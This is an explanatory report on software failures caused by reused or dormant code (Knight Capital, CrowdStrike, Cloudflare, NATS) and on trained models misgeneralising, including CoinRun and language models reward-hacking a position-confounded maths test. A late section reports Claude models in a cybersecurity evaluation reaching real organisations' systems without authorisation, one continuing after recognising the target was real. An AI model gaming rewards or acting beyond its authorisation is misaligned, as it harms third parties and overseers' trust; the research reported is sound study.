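Emergency financing kept Knight open on Friday, 3 August, and some large customers began sending it orders again. On Monday it raised $400 million by selling preferred shares to a group of investors. They could convert these into about 267 million new ordinary shares at $1.50 each, well below the market price. Judging by its results, Knight had an average of about 121 million ordinary shares during the quarter, so the investors gained a claim to well over half the company. Knight valued the discount at $373.4 million for accounting purposes, nearly as much as the cash it had raised.

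Business recovered unevenly. *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (Gandel, 2012) reports that volume on Knight Match, a trading system popular with high-frequency traders, fell by 44% in August. But other customers returned quickly enough that Knight would have made a small profit in the third quarter without the accident and the write-downs that followed. Knight also reorganised its senior management and had IBM review its processes, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*.

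In December 2012, Knight agreed to merge with Getco, a Chicago trading firm, and the two became KCG Holdings on 1 July 2013.

That October, the successor firm settled with the SEC for $12 million, less than 3% of the loss. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including how it installed software and responded to incidents. Knight had broken the market access rule and also rules on short selling, because Power Peg had marked short sales as ordinary ones and Knight had not arranged to borrow the shares. The penalty can't have added much to the incentive to avoid such accidents, because the loss had already ended Knight's independence.

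### Changes to the rules

The Knight case was the SEC's first under the market access rule, though WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that exchanges had already brought a few. The law firm advised other brokers to study the SEC's order because the agency had not issued formal guidance on the rule. The case showed that the SEC would apply the rule to how a firm installed its software and what old code it left on its servers, as well as to trading limits.

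The SEC also met with the industry in October 2012. *Exchanges Bank on 'Kill Switches' to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* (Flanagan, 2012) describes kill switches as one of the meeting's main results and reports that exchanges in the US and Europe were starting to introduce safeguards. An exchange's kill switch can work even if the broker's staff are confused or slow to act. The New York Stock Exchange had spotted the problem within minutes, so a kill switch might have shortened the episode considerably. But Power Peg was sending orders to several trading venues, and each would have had to cut Knight off.

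In March 2013, the SEC proposed a broader rule called Regulation SCI (for "systems compliance and integrity"), which it adopted in 2014. The rule requires exchanges and certain other market participants to have policies for designing, testing and monitoring their critical systems. WilmerHale points out that, among brokers, the proposal covered only those that ran sufficiently large trading venues of their own. The market access rule therefore remained the main safeguard for many brokers' order routers.

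The SEC used that rule again after an error at Goldman Sachs on 20 August 2013. A configuration error in new software turned conditional orders for options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) into live orders priced at $1 (SEC, 2015). Goldman sent about 16,000 mispriced orders in less than an hour and later paid a $7 million penalty. As at Knight, the SEC faulted the controls meant to keep the firm within its capital limit. The options exchanges cancelled or repriced many of Goldman's trades, but according to Themis Trading (2013), Knight had to honour its own.

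## Have reused and dormant code caused similar failures since?

Failures similar to those at Ariane 5 and Knight have continued, and some have affected far more people, but close repeats of either accident are harder to find. In the five cases below, no published finding traces the fault to software carried over from an older system, as on Ariane 5, or to a retired function that started again, as at Knight. Most of the cases resemble the two accidents in a more general way, because each involved an assumption that held until conditions changed.

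| Case | Assumption | What changed | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | The software has a value for every field in a detection rule | A new rule used a field that had no value | Widespread crashes of Windows computers |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Policy records have no blank fields | A record with blank fields reached every region | Errors in cloud services worldwide, for hours in some regions |
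| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A data file stays below a fixed size | Duplicate entries pushed the file over the limit | Errors on websites that use Cloudflare's network |
| UK air traffic control, 28 August 2023 | A waypoint name on a route refers to only one place | A flight from Los Angeles to Paris had two waypoints called DVL | More than 700,000 people affected, at a likely cost of £75 million to £100 million |
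| Google's London region, 20 October 2026 | A live power cable means that the building has power | Engineers had disconnected the live cable for repairs | Loss of one data centre zone and a disruption of about six hours |

### Code that had never run

CrowdStrike sells security software that looks for signs of an attack on customers' computers. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the program changes only with a new release, while the detection rules arrive separately as data files. This lets the company respond to new attacks without changing the program.

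In February 2024, a new release added a template for rules about how Windows programs communicate with each other. The template's definition had 21 fields, but the code behind it supplied values for only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because every rule written with the template had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value.

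On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one with a specific condition in the 21st field. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed. Part of the program runs inside the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed with it.

The fault had already passed several checks. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field, and so did the first live rules. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), those rules went out between 8 and 24 April and "performed as expected in production". A separate program checked the new rules before release, but it compared them with the template's definition, which had 21 fields, rather than with the code, which supplied 20 values. The Ariane equipment tests had a similar weakness because they compared the SRI with a specification that left out the trajectory.

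CrowdStrike needed one test with a specific condition in the 21st field, not more tests of the same kind. It now runs such a test for every field of every template and has begun to release new rules in stages. By 29 July, ten days after the "widespread outage" described in CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), about 99% of the Windows computers running its software were back online.

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 also began with code that had never run. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report. Requests to Google Cloud go through a program called Service Control, which checks that each one is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added code for a new kind of quota check and installed it one region at a time. The new code ran only when a policy required it, and no policy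 did yet, so the rollout showed that the rest of the program still worked but didn't test the new check.

Two weeks later, a policy change added a record with unintended blank fields. Google's database copied the record to every region within seconds. The new code tried to use a value that did not exist, and because it had no handler for this error, Service Control crashed. Each instance of Service Control restarted, read the same record and crashed again.

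Google's engineers handled the failure much better than Knight's. They were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had already built an off switch for this part of the program, and they finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one large American region, because so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database.

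In its incident report, Google blames the missing error handling and the lack of a feature flag, which would have let engineers enable the new check gradually, starting with internal projects. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers, but that would have happened only if a record with blank fields had arrived while the check was still limited to internal projects. If Google had enabled the check everywhere before any policy used it, the flag would have revealed no more than the staged installation did. An error handler would have worked in either case.

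*Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, calls the new check "dormant code". That stretches the term, since Google had not yet used the code, but the risk is much the same. Power Peg had been idle for nine years and Google's check for 14 days, and neither had a real test in its current form until it ran in live use.

### A limit with plenty of room

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 is the most similar of the five to Ariane's overflow. Cloudflare's network handles traffic between websites and their visitors, and one of its products scores each request to distinguish people from automated programs. The scoring depends on a file of "features". Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained that a change to database permissions caused the database to put multiple entries into this file (quoted in Willison, 2025). The file then exceeded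 a size limit in the software that loaded it, and the software failed.

Accounts of the file's size do not quite agree. Prince says that it doubled, while ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) reports growth from about 60 features to more than 200. Converge Digest gives the limit as 200. Doubling 60 features would have produced a file of 120, which would have loaded without trouble, so the number of features must have more than tripled if the other figures are right.

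Normal use therefore took up about 30% of the permitted size, so it never tested what happened at the limit. According to the error message Prince quotes, the code called a function that stops the program if an operation has failed. Programmers often use such a function when they believe that failure is impossible, much as the Ariane team left BH unprotected.

Unlike Ariane 5's high BH value, which resulted from a normal flight, Cloudflare's file was defective, so the limit was useful in detecting it. Cloudflare's mistake was to let the bad file stop the program, when the program could have rejected it and kept using the previous one.

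Cloudflare also sent the file to every machine on its network, and according to ThousandEyes (2025), the machines loaded a new version every five minutes. That left little time to test a file on a few machines first. Most services had recovered by 14:30 UTC and all of them by 17:06, after Cloudflare restored an earlier version of the file. Reverting worked here, unlike at Knight, because the old file still suited the job.

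### Identical backups that failed together

Both copies of the flight-planning system at NATS, the company that controls civilian aircraft over the UK, failed in less than 20 seconds on 28 August 2023. NATS wrote one detailed account of the failure, and an independent panel wrote the other, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

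The system receives flight plans from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, and extracts the part of each route that crosses UK airspace. Waypoints are named positions along a route, and Eurocontrol adds extra ones to the plan that the airline filed. A flight from Los Angeles to Paris caused the failure as follows:

1. The system found the point where the route entered UK airspace.
2. It looked for the exit point, but rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
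3. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain a DVL, but it was Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The system accepted the match, which meant that the flight left UK airspace long before entering it.
5. This impossible result raised an exception, and the system disconnected itself to keep bad data away from air traffic controllers.
6. The backup took over, received the same flight plan and did the same.

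The two copies had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly meant for hardware failures. The Ariane programme had provided its second SRI for the same reason and, as in the NATS system, the same software fault shut down both units.

Restarting the system didn't help, because the flight plan stayed at the front of the queue and stopped the system again each time it reconnected. NATS called the supplier after about four hours. Within 20 minutes of the first call, the supplier had shown staff how to move the flight plan aside, although nobody yet knew why it caused the failure.

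The shutdown rule is easier to defend here than on Ariane 5. NATS had four hours of stored flight data, staff who could enter plans by hand, and the power to keep aircraft on the ground. It reported no safety incident that day. A rocket in flight has no such alternatives, so shutting down in response to an error can destroy it.

The shutdown was still very disruptive, because manual entry could handle only about 60 plans an hour, compared with a typical 800 on a busy day. NATS argues that stopping was safest because the software could not determine whether one plan or many were at fault. But the system could have set one plan aside, raised an alarm and stopped only if the next plan failed too. Frequentis Comsoft, the supplier, objects that flight plan messages must not get lost, because later messages may update earlier ones. That is a reason to give the plan to a person, as NATS already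 did with other plans its systems rejected. The supplier did accept, with hindsight, that the design should have kept the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the primary.

The two accounts differ most on testing. NATS considers its tests reasonable, because nobody can try every combination of routes and this failure needed six conditions at once. The panel points out that NATS's own design document had a rule for duplicate waypoints, which the supplier missed when it wrote the code. The panel would have expected both NATS and the supplier to test that rule.

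The panel has the better argument, since somebody had already thought of the problem. However, a simple test might not have found it, because flight plans with duplicate names went through correctly unless all six conditions were met. Comparing the code with the design document line by line would have been more reliable.

The power-control equipment in Google's London region had a failure of the same type on 20 October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) describes a building with two main power cables (A and B), backup generators, and batteries that could carry the load for about five minutes. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, were supposed to start the generators if the mains supply failed.

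Engineers had opened the circuit breaker on cable B for repairs. The cable was still live up to the breaker, where the controllers measured its voltage. When an underground fault cut off cable A, the building lost its mains supply, but both controllers still detected voltage on B and did not start the generators. Staff then tried to switch to another supply remotely, but the controllers blocked this for the same reason. The batteries ran out before staff could complete the switch.

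The controllers ran identical logic and shared the same sensors, so the standby gave no protection. Their logic is correct whenever both breakers are closed, because a live cable then means the building has power. A generator test six days earlier had revealed the problem that led to the repairs, but not the error in the controllers. Google has since promised to review the code of such controllers before it puts a building into service, which suggests that its earlier reviews were incomplete.

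The outage cut off one of the region's three zones and lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes. It also slowed services in the other two, which received a sudden rush of work from the failed zone.

### Cases that almost fit

Ariane 5 had another accident connected with alignment on Flight VA241, on 25 January 2018. Before launch, the inertial units need the rocket's intended compass direction, or azimuth. ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) explains that this mission needed an azimuth of 70 degrees, but the units received the usual 90. The rocket flew 20 degrees too far south from the first seconds.

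ESA says the simulator test before each launch does not verify a few parameters because of their nature, apparently including this one. Standard quality checks also missed the error. According to Arianespace (2018), which operated the launch, the two satellites reached an orbit tilted 20 degrees to the equator instead of 3 and had to use their own engines to correct it.

VA241 is evidence about reused settings rather than reused code. It resembles the 1996 accident because a number that suited earlier flights did not suit this one. But people supplied that number, and the commission's analysis confirmed that the rocket and its flight program "operated perfectly".

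An outage of Google's Gemini service on 27 February 2026 is harder to classify. Google Cloud says the cause was a configuration change in a safety filter, which opened a code path that failed on certain requests. If that path had never run before, the outage belongs with the CrowdStrike and Google quota-check failures, but Google does not say whether it had.

### How common are the underlying conditions?

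Investigations that counted similar faults got different results. After its outage, CrowdStrike checked every template on every platform for other mismatches between the fields defined and the values supplied, and found none. That fault seems to have been isolated.

Duplicate waypoint names are common. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel cites an estimate that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a name with another. Yet the NATS system had processed over 15 million flight plans before one stopped it, because duplicate names caused a failure only in combination with an unusual route.

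Fifteen million successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because the system reached that number in less than five years. That is about 8,300 plans a day over roughly 1,800 days. At that rate, a fault that affects one plan in a million will appear about every four months, and one that affects one in 15 million will appear about every five years. A system that does the same thing thousands of times a day needs an extremely low error rate to go decades without a failure.

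Most technical trouble at NATS, which runs about 270 systems, never affects the public. Between January and October 2023, about 91% of the technical events its engineers managed were planned work, and 8.3% were technical incidents. Only two events delayed flights: the failure described above and a network fault.

### The cost of deleting code

Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have saved Knight, but deletion is not the right fix for all unused code. CrowdStrike's 21st field and Google's quota check were both unused, but their owners wanted them. A search for code that had not run recently would have found both, and the right response would have been to test them before first use rather than remove them.

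It is also hard to prove that nobody needs a piece of code. A function that runs only at the end of the year, or only in an emergency, looks unused most of the time. Deleting code is itself a change that somebody has to install on every machine, and Knight's accident began when a technician missed one of them.

Replacing old code also risks losing the knowledge built into it. NATS introduced its flight-planning system in 2018 to replace one that had become increasingly complex since 2004. The documentation for translating routes was not specific enough for the new system, so NATS wrote a new guide. The guide included the rule about duplicate waypoints, but the new code did not implement it. Rewriting a program means implementing every such rule correctly again, including those that matter once in 15 million cases.

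Suppose it costs $500 to check that a function is unused, delete it and test the result. Knight lost about $460 million, so deleting the function is worth the money if keeping it carries more than about a 1 in 920,000 chance ($500 / $460,000,000) of a loss that large.

Most unused code could not do as much damage as Knight Capital's Power Peg, which could send orders to the stock market without a working limit. A forgotten routine that formats reports, for example, might only produce a badly formatted report. A firm with limited time should start with the unused code that could do the most damage if it ran, and worry less about how old the code is.

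### Why these cases give no failure rate

All these cases were included because something went wrong. Successful reuse doesn't normally lead to an inquiry or a published root cause analysis. The cases can show how reused or unused code fails, but not how often or whether the alternative is any better.

Suppose that 10,000 projects reuse an existing component and 10 of them fail badly, while another 10,000 projects write a new one and 30 fail badly. Anyone who collected disasters involving reused code would find ten cases, even though projects that reused code failed a third as often as those that wrote new code. These figures are invented, and the real failure rate could just as easily be lower for new code.

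The selection is also uneven because cloud companies publish reports on their outages when customers demand them, whereas a broker or a manufacturer may say nothing unless a regulator forces it to. Four of the five cases date from 2024 or later, but this is poor evidence that such failures are becoming more frequent, since recent outages are easier to find and the biggest companies now serve more customers. The companies wrote most of the reports themselves and have reasons to present a failure as unforeseeable or already fixed.

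Without a failure rate, it is hard to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost. NATS estimated that it would cost £10.75 million a year to employ enough extra staff to replace 80% of the system's capacity by hand during the busiest seven months. A failure like that of August 2023 costs £75 million to £100 million. If one happened every five years, the average loss would be £15 million to £20 million a year, and hiring the staff might save money. If one happened every 20 years, the average loss would be £3.75 million to £5 million a year, less than the staff would cost.

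One failure in five years is too little evidence to tell which is closer to the truth, because even a failure that happens once in 20 years on average has about a 22% chance of occurring within the first five (1 - e^(-5/20)). NATS also warned that so much manual entry would itself introduce dangerous errors, and the panel agreed that the extra staff were not justified.

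## Do trained models go wrong when conditions differ from training?

Trained models often go wrong in new conditions, and one common reason is that more than one rule fits their training data. After the Ariane accident, engineers could read the alignment routine's source code and work out what it would do on a different trajectory, but nobody can yet read a large trained model that way. Its developers mostly know how it behaved in the cases they tried, and several rules could have produced that behaviour.

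### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a model has to learn from examples how to turn English statements into yes/no questions, such as "The dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?" One rule that works is to move the first auxiliary verb (a word like "can" or "will") to the front. Another is to move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules move the same word in short sentences, and also in sentences where a second clause comes at the end.

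| Used in | Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main clause's auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The dog can swim | Can the dog swim? | Can the dog swim? |
| Training | The dog can chase the cat that will run | Can the dog chase the cat that will run? | Can the dog chase the cat that will run? |
| Testing | The dog that can bark will swim | Can the dog that bark will swim? | Will the dog that can bark swim? |

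A model that learned the first rule gets every training example right but produces nonsense on the last sentence. A million more training sentences like the first two would not help, because both rules handle them correctly. CrowdStrike's tests had the same weakness, because all 12 used a wildcard in the one field that mattered.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained 79 language models until each had a perfect score on sentences where the two rules agree. On new sentences where the rules disagree, the models split into two groups. One group followed the first-auxiliary rule and got most of the sentences wrong, while the other followed the main-clause rule and got most right.

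The training examples fit both rules equally well, although English speakers may not notice this because the main-clause rule feels so natural to them. Which rule a model learns must therefore depend on something else, such as the model's design, its earlier training or the random numbers that training starts from.

### Models that score alike and then differ

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, most of them at Google, calls a training procedure "underspecified" if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the usual test. That test uses examples the developers have set aside from the same source as the training data. The paper begins with a case simple enough to work out by hand.

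Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. A forecaster can estimate only this difference from early case counts. In an invented example, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, while β = 0.7 and D = 2 give 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Cases double every three and a half days either way, so the forecaster can't tell from those counts which pair of values is right.

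The two versions later diverge sharply. In a population without immunity, the average patient infects βD other people, which is 3 in the first version and 1.4 in the second. In this standard model, the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which is 30% for the first version and less than 5% for the second.

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same ambiguity in large models. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition model, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the random choices made during training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was almost no help in predicting its accuracy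 on the pixelated pictures.

They found similar differences in models closer to practical use. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the usual test. In another experiment, 100 copies of the language model BERT learned to judge how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well, but some relied far more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between a copy's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

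The evidence from skin images is weaker. Accuracy for one skin type varied between copies more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but the researchers checked four skin types. By chance alone, at least one of four independent checks would give a result that strong about 11% of the time (1 − 0.97⁴). The researchers call the finding exploratory.

Underspecification explains little of the overall drop in accuracy on the pixelated pictures. Average accuracy fell 56 points, from 75.9% to 19.7%, while individual copies typically differed from the average by only two or three points, so most of the loss was common to all the copies. Underspecification does explain why a developer cannot tell which of two equally good models will hold up better.

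D'Amour and colleagues recognise a separate problem, in which using the wrong clue improves the test score. They cite a skin cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any copy trained to do as well as possible on those pictures would use the ink, so comparing copies would not reveal the fault.

### Lost ability and wrong aim

A model that fails in new conditions may have lost its ability, or it may still have it but use it for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in the same agent, a program that chooses actions. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order that changed each time. During training, it learned to follow a partner that always took the correct order.

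When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost ability and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they gave it a partner that took the wrong order, it still steered around obstacles as well as ever, but it followed the partner from one wrong sphere to the next, even though it received a penalty at each one and could observe those penalties. During training, following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order had required the same behaviour.

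The second failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained model in a new situation competently pursues an aim that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines the term for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by giving it rewards for what it does. Under this definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward".

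They make "capably" precise by comparing two explanations of the path an agent takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is following a fixed pattern of responses without one:

- p_agt(path) = the sum, over all possible goals, of the probability of the path given that goal × the prior probability of the goal
- p_dev(path) = the same sum over fixed patterns of responses instead of goals

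If p_agt is larger than p_dev on average and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. The researchers tested this on computer-generated paths across a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to the goal's old position were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable outside such small environments. In their other experiments, they had to infer the agent's goal from its behavior.

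Shah and colleagues offer a broader definition that does not depend on rewards. Under this definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting has the capabilities required for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead. They count a model as capable of a task if it could do the task well after a little tuning. The definition does not require the model to want anything or to represent the goal internally.

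The two definitions can classify the same failure differently. Suppose an agent walks past a coin because it recognises coins only when they are next to a wall. Under Langosco's definition, this would be goal misgeneralisation if the agent still moved purposefully towards something else. Under Shah's, it would be goal misgeneralisation only if the agent could quickly learn to collect the coin.

Whether a model has lost ability or has the wrong aim matters when fixing it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions would help if the agent were incompetent, but could make things worse if it had the wrong aim, because it would pursue that aim more effectively. In the sphere experiment, an agent that stood still would have scored higher than the competent one, whose score was well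 below zero.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, avoiding obstacles and monsters. The coin is the only source of reward. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can always test an agent on levels it has never seen.

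Langosco and colleagues normally trained their agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

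Going to the coin and moving right had earned the same reward in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity". Langosco and colleagues think moving right was probably easier to learn.

An agent running to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the researchers measured how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The real agent missed slightly less often, so it may have responded to the coin a little, although it could also have been slightly better at getting through the levels.

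The researchers also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right. When they made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going all 114 times it got that far. But a second part of the system, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest value to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was present made no clear difference to its estimates. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so "the agent's goal was to move right" is a fair description of the agent's behaviour but not of the whole system.

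In a further experiment, the researchers placed the coin at random in some training levels. Doing this in just 2% of them made the agent go for the coin far more often in testing, and higher percentages helped more. With the usual 100,000 levels, 2% would be 2,000.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps explain why so few levels can matter. Here α is the share of training levels on which the two goals require different behaviour, and β is the same share in later use. If α is zero, an agent that ignores the coin loses nothing, so training has nothing to correct. If α is 2%, such an agent misses the coin on up to 20 levels in every 1,000, and training can improve its score by changing its aim. The dangerous case is when α is very close to zero and β is close to one, as in the original CoinRun experiment.

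The remedy was easy to apply, but someone had to know what to vary. CoinRun's designers created the game to measure how well agents cope with new levels, and its levels already differed widely in layout and difficulty. That variety did not prevent this failure because the coin was always in the same place.

### The same effect in language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a test for language models similar to CoinRun. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions where the right option was always A, and rewarded models for choosing it. As a control, they trained the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled. They then tested both versions on 135 new questions with shuffled options. They used models from three families (Qwen2.5, Llama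 3 and Gemma 3) and repeated the training with up to three random seeds.

Many of the models learned to choose A. The control version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, answered about 67% of the test questions correctly and chose A 33% of the time. The version trained with the answer always at A got about 26% right, roughly the same as guessing, and chose A 99% of the time. Accuracy for the larger Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%.

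Some of these models could still do the maths. In one question about juice box prices, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a difference of $2, which was option D, but then chose option A, $3. Another AI model, acting as judge, found this pattern of sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while a stricter check that only looked for the correct number found it in 19%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both figures are far above the control version's 6% and 0%.

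The bias towards option A also spread beyond maths. On 50 questions from subjects such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% for the control. Asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, the model chose killing 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. Someone who saw only the first of these results might have concluded that maths training had made the model violent.

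Every answer these models saw in training was correct, so a check for wrong labels would have found nothing. But the experiment makes the shortcut unusually easy to learn. Real data rarely have a pattern this perfect, and the first stage of training rewarded answers that consisted only of a letter. Solving a maths problem without writing anything down is hard, so this probably pushed the models to choose answers by position instead. Even so, the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept answering correctly under the same training. Llama 3.1-8B did not, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

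Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what fills the gap when training data don't settle the matter. Their models had to choose a ship for a trading route. The researchers first gave some models documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and gave others documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both groups on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the profit motive always pointed to the same ship. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data.)

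Versions of GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study, learned opposite rules from identical examples. When the two motives conflicted in testing, the versions followed their earlier reading. The charter version obeyed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit version took the most profitable choice 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter version's obedience fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit version's preference for profit fell from 92% to 46%. In CoinRun, 2% was also enough to make a large difference. The matching figure is a coincidence, but the two results have a similar explanation. Training on examples that fit both rules doesn't favour either one, so a few examples that separate the rules can outweigh thousands that do not. But 164 careless examples could just as easily undo an intended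 motive.

Questioning the models would not have revealed the change, because in ordinary conversation the charter versions with and without the 2% showed about the same knowledge of the charter and support for it. In a related experiment with a different model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the final training used rewards instead of examples. Some of the resulting models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still picked the profitable ship. Baines and colleagues warn that their methods may differ from those of the leading AI companies, which publish little about this stage of training.

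### The evaluation incidents of July 2026

Conditions can also differ from those described in a model's instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes tests in which the company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access, and in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, they reached the systems of three real organisations without authorisation. By the company's account, the models mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise, but three models responded differently to signs that it was real. One recognised this in its written reasoning and continued, one considered the possibility but dismissed it, and the newest concluded that the target was real and stopped. The disclosure is good evidence that the instructions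 were false and of what the models wrote. It is weaker evidence of what they "believed", Anthropic's word, because a model's written reasoning does not always determine what it does, as the juice-box answer shows. Anthropic also cautions that these were three separate incidents and not a controlled comparison, so they don't establish that newer models judge their situation better. The incidents are not a clear case of goal misgeneralisation either. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The company has an obvious interest in that reading, and when it published the account it was still discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

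### When models generalised as intended

Models do not always learn the wrong rule, even when the data allow it. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to learn rules about tokens, the units of text that language models process. In some of the training sets, every token always played the same role, so a model could either learn the rule or memorise each token's role. The researchers then reversed the roles in testing, so memorising would give the wrong answer.

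Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test if the pattern in training had been perfect. Models with a larger vocabulary passed it whatever the pattern had been. Perhaps memorising a role for each of many tokens is harder than learning one rule, though this is an inference. If so, models are most likely to learn a shortcut when it is simpler than the intended rule, as "go right" was in CoinRun.

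Variety in training helped in another of Shah and colleagues' experiments. An agent in a simple game had to collect apples, and to pick up shields only while monsters were around. Monsters were almost always present in 25-step games, and an agent trained on these kept collecting shields in 200-step games long after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step games had never played 200 steps either, but they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 because they had experienced stretches without monsters.

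A model can also generalise well to most kinds of new input but fail on one. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of how to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it produced unnecessary questions, such as "What's 6?" for 6 + 2.

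In one version of the ship experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the models on only five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had earlier read documents about the charter, and 19% if it had read unrelated documents. For a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Reading about the rules clearly helped, but not enough to rely on. The benefit shrank when the documents no longer included examples of models following those two rules.

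*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that was trained with the coin always on the right and still went for the coin in the test levels. It kept learning in those levels, without receiving any information about rewards. This test is easier than Langosco's, in which the agent had no chance to adapt, but a system may be able to keep learning after its release.

### Predicting which rule a model will follow

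If developers could predict how a model would resolve an ambiguity, they would not need training data that covered every case. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make such predictions for agents that learned to find an object, such as a red cross, in a small maze. They trained 108 agents, most of them on one object and then another, and tested each on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

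Training did not teach the agents which of two unfamiliar objects to prefer, but Brown and Young found that their preferences were consistent. They gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that a bigger difference in scores meant a more reliable preference. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

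Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their own maze experiment. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. A pattern found in one experiment may therefore not hold in another.

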